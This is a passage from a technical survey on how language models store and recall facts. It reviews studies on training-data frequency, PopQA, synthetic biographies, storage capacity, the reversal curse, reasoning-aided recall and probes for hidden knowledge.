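The labels in this test may also be faulty. In the published example, the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr is labelled "child". But the prompt defines "child" to mean that the object is the subject's child, which would make Aage the parent. This may partly explain why some models scored under 5%, far below the one-third expected from random choice among three options.

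### When memorised data makes a score invalid

Whether memorised answers invalidate a score depends on what the score is meant to predict. If a trivia test is meant to measure how many facts a model can state, an answer the model learned from an encyclopedia is valid evidence. An answer learned from a leaked copy of the test is worse evidence, because the model will do better on the test's questions than on others of the same kind. Such a leak can affect scores without any fine-tuning, whereas T5's scores were inflated because it repeated answers to similar fine-tuning questions. In entity typing, a model that labels Obama an ex-president may likewise have learned this from the news or from the dataset, and in either case it can label him correctly in a new sentence.

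Graph completion is different because its purpose is to find facts that the graph lacks. A model that had memorised all of Wikidata would score perfectly on triples held back from Wikidata but would have nothing to add to the real graph. Even if a model learned the held-back facts from ordinary text, its score may overstate how well it would find missing ones. Facts truly missing from Wikidata are probably rarer in other texts too, so the model is less likely to have stored them.

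A language model that recommends films benefits from knowing that *Toy Story* is an animated comedy, and knowing the film's ID number in MovieLens is harmless. But if the model already knows what a particular user rated next, the test is invalid, because in real use a user's future choices are not in the pretraining data. Such leakage also makes comparisons with conventional recommenders unfair, because those systems learn only from the training part of the dataset.

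For ontology alignment, medical synonyms from UMLS are legitimate knowledge if a hospital wants to match two vocabularies that use standard terms. They help much less with a company's internal abbreviations, and a high score on the Bio-ML tasks wouldn't show this limitation. Memorised identifiers can also help or harm, depending on the task. Remembering that P178 means "developer" is useful for searching Wikidata, but using P178 in a query for a private graph is an error, as it was in the masked prompts.

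## Experiments that trace or control the training data

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the facts a question is about, rather than infer from the model's behaviour what it was trained on. They can also write or alter the text themselves and train small models on it, so they know exactly which facts it contains. Both approaches help show whether correct answers depend on facts in the training text, and how often a fact has to appear there before a model can use it.

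### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents from which a model could have learned each answer. They used a program to link the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to entries in a knowledge graph, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and the answer, Florence.

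Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mentioned both entities. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

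The number of documents mentioning both entities is only a rough measure of how often a model saw the fact. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. Counting only the documents that mention Dante, or only those that mention Florence, predicted accuracy less well. For questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both entities, these simpler counts were unrelated to accuracy, so the effect is not just that models do better on famous names.

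Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons other than rarity, so Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of removing relevant documents from the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's entity, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents. It changed little on the others, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The second model had about 30% less text to train on, which probably explains a small part of the drop.

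The forecast about model size in "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" has held up less well. BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions from Natural Questions rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in size. Extrapolating this trend gave an estimate that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions. By 2023, GPT-4 could already answer most Natural Questions, though that result combines common and rare facts. The forecast assumed that only size would change, but newer models also have more training text and better training methods.

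### Page views and PopQA

Counting documents takes a lot of computation and is impossible when the training data is secret. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead measures popularity by the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article about the question's subject. It introduces PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, many about obscure subjects, made from Wikidata triples with 16 relations, such as occupation, author and director.

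GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects. Two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000, so the much larger GPT-3 had little advantage. These scores probably overstate what the models had stored about obscure subjects. For relations such as country and sport, accuracy was high whether or not the subject was popular, which suggests that the models guessed from names or gave the most common answer.

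The researchers then added the top passage from a Wikipedia search to each prompt. The table shows how this changed GPT-3's answers, as a share of all questions.

| | Right with a passage | Wrong with a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a passage | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without a passage | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41% overall, but it also turned a right answer into a wrong one for 10% of the questions. The retrieved passage contained the answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 88% of the cases where retrieval helped. Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects, while for popular ones GPT-3 did as well or better without it.

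Mallen and colleagues therefore had their system search only when the page views fell below a threshold set separately for each relation. The best version, which also used background passages written by GPT-3, scored 46.5%, about 5 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. The AgREE system for completing knowledge graphs later used a similar idea but let the language model decide when to search.

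### Searching everything a model has read

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are old, but newer work with better records of the training data confirms the link between frequency and accuracy. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, after labelling the entity mentions in the text, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. On PopQA, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

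A model could forget a fact even if it appeared often in training. Gottesman and colleagues found that, between saved versions, the largest model forgot about 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in that stretch of training and learned about 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. A single test at the end of training misses facts that the model could produce earlier.

*NanoKnow* (February 2026) checks whether the answers to questions in Natural Questions and SQuAD appear in the training data of the nanochat models, which consists of 97 million educational web pages. For each question, a search engine returns the 100 most relevant pages, and a program keeps those that contain the answer. A language model then reads the text around the answer and removes pages where the match is a coincidence, such as one that mentions South Carolina but not the basketball title that the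 question is about. At least one page remained for 66.2% of the questions in Natural Questions and 70.9% of those in SQuAD.

Without documents, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. A difference in general difficulty can't explain much of the gap, because when the prompt included SQuAD's own passages, the model answered 67.2% of the supported questions and 55.4% of the unsupported ones.

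The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared on more than 50 pages as when it appeared on one to five. Models with 561 million parameters showed no such effect, which *NanoKnow* attributes to a lack of capacity. But these models scored under 3% on Natural Questions even when the prompt contained the answer, so they may have been unable to do the task. The experiments also support Mallen and colleagues' finding that giving a model a bad passage can lower its accuracy. An irrelevant passage lowered one 1.9-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 19.8% to 15.2%.

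In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (January 2026), Kusuma, Qorib and Ng used a model's training data to decide when the model ought to answer. They searched the public training data of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model for the answers to TriviaQA questions, and called a question answerable if a single document contained the necessary information. Llama 3.1 8B judged the documents, and its judgements matched those of human annotators in 82.8% of cases.

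Earlier work had treated a question as unanswerable if the model didn't get it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues report that 94.7% of the questions with that label were answerable from Pythia's training data, the same share as in their whole test set (10,672 of 11,266). A model's failure to answer correctly every time therefore gives almost no information about whether the fact was in the data. Pythia answered only about 31% of the answerable questions correctly, and it was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

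Giving Pythia relevant documents from its own training data raised its F-score from 30.8% to 40.0%. This score combines the accuracy of the model's attempted answers with the share of answerable questions it got right. Adding two fine-tuned components, one to reject unhelpful documents and one to answer, raised the score to 58.6%. Always choosing the right document for the model gave 68.3% with documents from Pythia's training data and 60.6% with those supplied by TriviaQA. The researchers infer that text a model has seen before helps it more than new text. But they selected the training documents because these contained the answer, whereas TriviaQA's documents were gathered automatically and don't always support the answer.

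### Synthetic biographies

Searches of real text can't rule out that the corpus also contains the test question. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program picked the attributes at random and filled them into sentence templates to produce each person's biography, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

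In one experiment, researchers pretrained small networks on biographies of a group of people, fine-tuned them on questions about half the group, and tested them on questions about the other half. Correct answers about the second half had to come from the biographies, because the networks had seen no questions about those people.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that networks trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Networks trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, answered over 96.6% correctly. The networks had memorised the text in both cases, so they differed only in their ability to use it.

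The researchers used a probe that reads a network's internal vectors to look for the cause. If the network had been trained on varied wordings, the probe could recover a person's attributes from the vectors at the person's name, whereas training on a single wording left the information spread over the rest of the biography. A question supplies the name but not the earlier sentences, so it lacks the context the network needs to recall the answer.

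Mixing questions about half the people into the pretraining text also raised accuracy on questions about the other half to 86.6%, even when each biography had only one wording. Giving varied biographies to only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, improved accuracy for people with only one biography. Real corpora contain many accounts of famous people, so a model may learn from them how to store facts about obscure people in a form it can use to answer questions.

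Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, inserted 28,108 Wikidata facts into web text from 10 to 10,000 times each and trained models with between 137 million and 3 billion parameters. As repetition increased, performance on multiple-choice questions about the facts rose and then collapsed, eventually falling below that of models that had never seen the facts. Larger models peaked at fewer repetitions. A lack of varied wording may explain the collapse. The inserted sentences came from fixed templates, so at high frequencies the models may have memorized them word for word without learning to answer questions about them.

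### How much a model can hold

In a later paper, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much factual information a network can store, measured in bits. A value picked at random from D possibilities takes log₂ D bits to store, because each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. After enough training, networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter.

The invented people make it easy to work out what this means. The table shows the number of bits needed for one person's attributes.

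| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Recording which of the 160 million possible names are in use adds about 3 bits per person, bringing the total to roughly 51 bits. A network with a billion parameters can store about 2 billion bits, so it could hold the attributes of around 40 million people.

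Reaching 2 bits per parameter required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, or roughly 20 million people in this example. When seven eighths of the training text was low-value, networks stored 20 times less of the useful information at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, apparently because the networks learned which text was worth storing. Real web text contains a lot of material that no one will ask about, so these results help explain why models struggle with rare facts.

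By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A real model uses much of this capacity for other things. Compressing the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a different estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and another that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. It proposes using the link between size and stored facts to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they can state.

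### Training on text without names

Cohen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, one on ordinary text and the other on text with placeholders for names. At 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on the LAMA facts without a supporting passage was 34.7% for the model trained on ordinary text and 3.9% for the model trained on text with placeholders.

This is strong evidence that the ordinary model's score depended on facts in its training text. Both models learned English grammar and the task format, and both were fine-tuned on the same LAMA examples. If these had been enough to produce the score, the second model should have done nearly as well. Its scores with a supporting passage showed that it was not a weaker model overall. Replacing names lowered the average closed-book score on LAMA and SQuAD from 34.1% to 2.9%, while hiding random words at the same rate lowered it only to 28.7%.

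The size of the drop is less certain, because the test queries also contained placeholders. Cohen and colleagues list the same score, 2.9%, for the model without names when the queries kept their real names. This would answer the objection if they measured it separately, but they may have copied it from the placeholder test, since the figures are identical and their discussion of the real-name test covers only other benchmarks. Placeholders also prevent a model from guessing a common answer, such as "London" for a British birthplace. Such guesses did fairly well in the original LAMA tests, so part of the drop may come from losing them rather than from losing facts.

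A further experiment suggests that a model can retain stored facts through later training. An ordinary model's average closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5% after continued training on text without names.

The amount of text mattered less than its content. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% on LAMA after 2.5 billion tokens, most of them from Wikipedia, and 27.3% after 10 billion tokens from a broader mixture. LAMA's Wikidata facts are the kind found in Wikipedia articles, so the broader mixture may have diluted these facts, much as the low-value text did in the biography experiments.

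### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning is a poor way to add missing facts to a model. The researchers first tested which facts a model could already state, then fine-tuned it on closed-book questions with different shares of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before. The number of extra errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

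A plausible explanation is that training on a fact the model does not know teaches it to state an answer that its weights do not support. Forgetting may also contribute, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiments. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a mathematical law for forgetting.

The damage appeared mainly when the model trained long enough to learn the unknown facts, so stopping early avoided most of it. This matters for many fine-tuned systems in question answering and graph completion, because their training sets contain thousands of facts that nobody checked against what the model already knew. T5 reached its best accuracy on trivia after a few hundred steps, and further training might have taught it mostly to make up answers.

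### From small models to large ones

Most of the controlled experiments used networks with at most a few billion parameters, far smaller than the best current models. There is some reason to think the mechanisms are similar. Zucchet and colleagues point to earlier studies in which small networks trained on invented biographies stored and used facts much as large language models do. The link between frequency and accuracy also appears in models ranging from about a billion parameters to BLOOM's 176 billion.

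The exact numbers are less likely to carry over. The forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters was extrapolated from a line through existing models, and the collapse from too much repetition began at a different point for each network size. Cohen and colleagues trained on at most 20 billion tokens and say it is an open question whether their results would hold with trillions. A leading model is also trained on many accounts of any well-known fact, so the problem of a single wording should mostly affect obscure facts.

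A small model that can't answer a question about a rare fact may never have stored it, but the leading models seem to have stored many of the rare facts they fail to recall.

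## Experiments that separate stored facts from recalled facts

Suppose a model can't name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Its weights may lack the fact, or they may contain it but the model may fail to recall it when asked that question. Neither a test score nor a search of the training data can distinguish these cases. Researchers therefore test the same model on the same fact in several ways, for example by showing it the original text, reversing the question or letting it reason first.

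### Encoding and knowledge in WikiProfile

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to separate stored facts from recalled facts. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Every fact links a subject to an object that the article mentions later. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject.

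| Task | Questions | Example | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The article up to the point where it names the band's bassist | encoding |
| Question in context | 1 | The same text, then a question about the bassist's name | encoding |
| Direct question | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | knowledge |
| Reverse question | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | knowledge |
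| Multiple choice | 4 | The direct and reverse questions with four options | recognition |

The first two tasks recreate the conditions in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds at either task, and knows the fact if it succeeds on all four direct and reverse questions. Each model answered every question eight times. Success means that more than half of the answers were correct, excluding those graded as neither correct nor incorrect.

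The models did the encoding tasks without thinking, which here means writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer. They answered the other questions both with and without it. The results sort facts into five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
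- **Encoding failure:** it neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- **Inference without encoding:** it fails both encoding tasks but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

The table gives the share of facts with each profile, in per cent, for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
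|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 25% to 33%. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, so it seems to work mainly by helping a model recall facts it has already encoded.

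Small models lacked most of the facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

For a leading model, long-tail facts are apparently much harder to recall than popular ones but only slightly less likely to be in the weights. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second.

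### How far to trust the gap

The definition of knowing a fact is stricter than the definition of encoding one, and this alone would produce a gap. A model that failed each task 10% of the time, independently, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, although no task is harder than another. Real failures aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller. A gap remains in a fairer comparison, where GPT-5 answered both direct questions for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The figure of 25% to 33% is best read as the share of facts on which a model fails at least one of four questions.

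A second objection is that the encoding tasks supply a good deal of text, with a median of 100 words. A model might infer the answer from this context without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues took several precautions:

- They barred thinking from the encoding tasks.
- The context never contains the answer.
- The program that chose the facts was told to avoid easy guesses, such as "South Africa" as the home of an airline based in Johannesburg.
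- Further checks kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers, and a later check for trivial or mismatched questions removed another 31.5% of the facts that had reached it.

Gemma 3 1B received the same context and encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely infer the answer from the text. GPT-5 guesses much better, but guessing could hardly explain its score. Even if it could infer half of the facts it hadn't stored, it would need to have stored about 91% to reach 95%. A direct check would give the models passages about events after their training and count how many they complete correctly.

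The wording of the questions made no significant difference to overall success rates in any of 104 statistical tests. A model could still have recalled one fact only with the first wording and another only with the second, because such differences can cancel out in the overall rate.

### The reversal curse

The reverse questions in WikiProfile test a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the weakness in terms that fit a knowledge graph, as handling a relation from a to b but having trouble with the inverse relation from b to a. For example, a model trained only on "Paris is the capital of France" might complete "Paris is the capital of" correctly and still fail to name the capital of France.

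This failure is unlikely with the fact about Paris, because texts state it in many different ways. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because word frequencies are uneven. A few facts appear very often, and most appear rarely, perhaps in only one direction. The paper's remedy is to train on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names intact.

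On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

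An earlier experiment offers a different explanation of the multiple-choice result. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on facts about invented celebrities. Some training sentences began with the person's name and others with a description, such as the composer of a certain symphony. The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores in per cent. The score for open answers is the percentage of the reference answer's words that they contain. Guessing among the four multiple-choice options would score 25%.

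| Training sentence begins with | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| name | name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| description | description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| description | name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The second row shows that the reversal curse largely disappears when the model can choose from a list of answers. A model that had learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of" a certain film almost never produced her name when given the film, but it usually picked her from four options. The options contain the names, so the model can start from each name and recall what it learned about that person in the order it learned it. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even if the question had supplied only a description.

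The last row shows the opposite failure. A model that had learned the description before the name could produce the name in answer to an open question but did little better than chance at picking it from a list. It still started from the names, and it had not learned to get from a name to the description. In one case the right composer was among the options, but the model credited the symphony to someone else.

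Multiple choice therefore removes the gap by turning one reverse question into several direct ones. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has stored the fact in both directions, so the WikiProfile result is weaker evidence than it seems.

There is also some evidence that the two directions are stored in separate places in the weights. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) reduced the reversal curse by training the model to restore hidden words. BERT then correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. The score was 0% when training never hid the first entity of a fact and the model therefore never had to predict it.

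Even in the successful models, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier couldn't distinguish these pairs from certain pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models had stored the reversed fact as an additional entry, though they didn't rule out a more complicated link between the two. If this also holds for large models, they fail some reverse questions because they have no reverse entry to recall. WikiProfile wouldn't detect this, because its encoding tasks test only the direct order.

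### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. These gains are surprising because naming a band's first venue involves no steps to work through.

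*Thinking to Recall* (March 2026) looked for the cause in three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and from 1,000 Wikidata triples. The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

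where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that answers a question correctly in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 42%.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain often grew with k, which suggests that reasoning produced correct answers the model would otherwise almost never have given. Varied guessing can also raise pass@k when k is high, since a hundred different guesses at a year will often include the right one. But single answers also became more accurate, and Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think were more consistent when they did.

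Reasoning helped no more with questions labelled as complex than with simple ones, although only about 100 questions were labelled as complex. The researchers therefore tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first possible explanation was that reasoning gives the network more computation before it has to answer. One test replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Without any reasoning, accuracy was 0.206 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.457 on the Wikidata questions. The filler raised these scores to 0.262 and 0.554. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

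With ordinary reasoning, accuracy was 0.279 and 0.569, so filler alone produced at least three quarters of the gain in single answers. Filler fell short of ordinary reasoning over the full range of k. The second explanation, factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall, and it accounted for most of the remaining gain.

One experiment tested whether the facts a model recalls while reasoning help it answer. A program extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and deleted any statement that revealed the answer. The model then answered again, given only this list. The list worked better than filler text of the same length, even with reasoning turned off, and on the Wikidata questions it could match full reasoning.

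In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the other kings. The program deleted an answer only where the text linked it to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in the list. The effect may therefore be somewhat overstated.

Priming is risky because the model may invent the facts it lists. The researchers used a model with web search to check those facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the listed facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the Wikidata questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

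Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. A much smaller gap remained. Part of it may be a statistical artefact, since they measured it by the slope of a fitted line, which random error in the data flattens. Keeping only the reasoning with true facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but a system that can search the web to check those facts could also look up the answer.

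Ma and Hewitt tried to train recall directly in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, rewarding the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS for correct answers without constraining its reasoning. The scores below are the percentage of questions for which the model's extracted answer contained a reference answer.

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
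|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 | 30.7 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning | 63.8 | 31.5 | 4.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 34.9 | 4.1 |

The 4-point gain on Natural Questions is the best evidence of improved recall. Some of the 10-point gain on TriviaQA may come from test questions that repeat training questions, as happened with T5. The change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

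The reasoning grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average but didn't become noticeably better, and the right answer often appeared earlier. This fits the filler experiment, in which reasoning without any content also helped.

### Facts that a model stores but never produces

A model may store facts that it fails to produce even in a hundred attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge, which they define as facts that a model's internal computations reveal better than its output does. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from Wikidata triples about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

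For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. The knowledge score K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher rating. They compared three main ways of rating an answer:

- the probability that the model would write it
- the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked if it was correct
- the output of a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal vectors

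One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Ranking by the probability of "True" did so in 5, and ranking with the probe did so in all 8. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

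On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based rating, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, but when the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe rated it above all the others.

Luck is unlikely to explain this when there are many wrong candidates. But the researchers took the added answer from the dataset, not from the model, so the probe might be responding to a difference in style. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context could bring out such facts without a probe.

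### Judging an answer and producing one

In the Volvo example, the model was better at judging "Volvo Buses" than at writing it. Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in every combination of model and relation they tested. Answers were ranked more accurately by asking the model whether each one was correct than by using the probability that the model would write it.

There are several likely reasons. Completing (Volvo B58, manufacturer, ?) requires the model to rank the right name above every other, including more famous ones, whereas judging (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses) requires it to assess only one name. That name can itself help the model recall related facts, as the options did in the multiple-choice tests. Partial knowledge is also often enough for judging. For example, a model that recalls only who won a match can reject any score in which the other team wins.

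To test the difference between stored and recalled facts directly, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The models learned to judge statements about the facts before they could produce the answers. After further training on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the answers but could still judge many of the statements.

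Released models showed a similar difference on real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for half of the basketball games it was asked about, which were from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Guessing alone would average 50% on this task, so 84% is equivalent to identifying 68% of the scores and guessing on the rest. That 68% is still well above the 50% it could produce when asked, although some of the difference may come from partial knowledge.

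Reasoning helped less here than in the other studies. More reasoning hardly changed how often the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models answered correctly. The facts were mostly numbers, such as share prices and lottery draws, and related facts may do little to help a model recall them.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge claims from many sources, comparing 18 methods on nine datasets. The score is the probability that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing would get 50%.

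| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's words | 70.9 | 68.8 |
| Asking the model | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| INTRA, a classifier that reads the middle layers | 77.7 | 73.3 |
| Asking the model, with web search results | 77.7 | 77.5 |

With INTRA, Llama judged claims as well using only its own weights as it did using search results. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without search, so larger models probably need the classifier less. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't ask the models to produce the same facts, so their results show how well models judge claims without search, but not whether models judge facts better than they recall them.

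In tests on triples, language models are usually better at judging whether a fact is true than at producing it. This supports using a language model to check another system's suggestions, as PKGC does in knowledge graph completion. But models can also accept wrong answers, especially ones that used to be correct. After Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones. When tested on weekly American song charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept the wrong song for a position if it had held that position a week earlier. A curator who asks a model whether a former minister is still in office could get a wrong "yes" in the same way.

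The evidence for ontology mappings is less direct. Lushnei and colleagues had models judge mappings that LogMap proposed, while Sousa and colleagues had other models write alignments for different ontologies, so their results can't be compared. The same reasons should apply, since producing a mapping means finding one class among tens of thousands, while judging one means comparing two classes. Mistakes also tend to occur when a wrong candidate is nearly right, as when GenOM's judge accepted a match between a drug and its salt.
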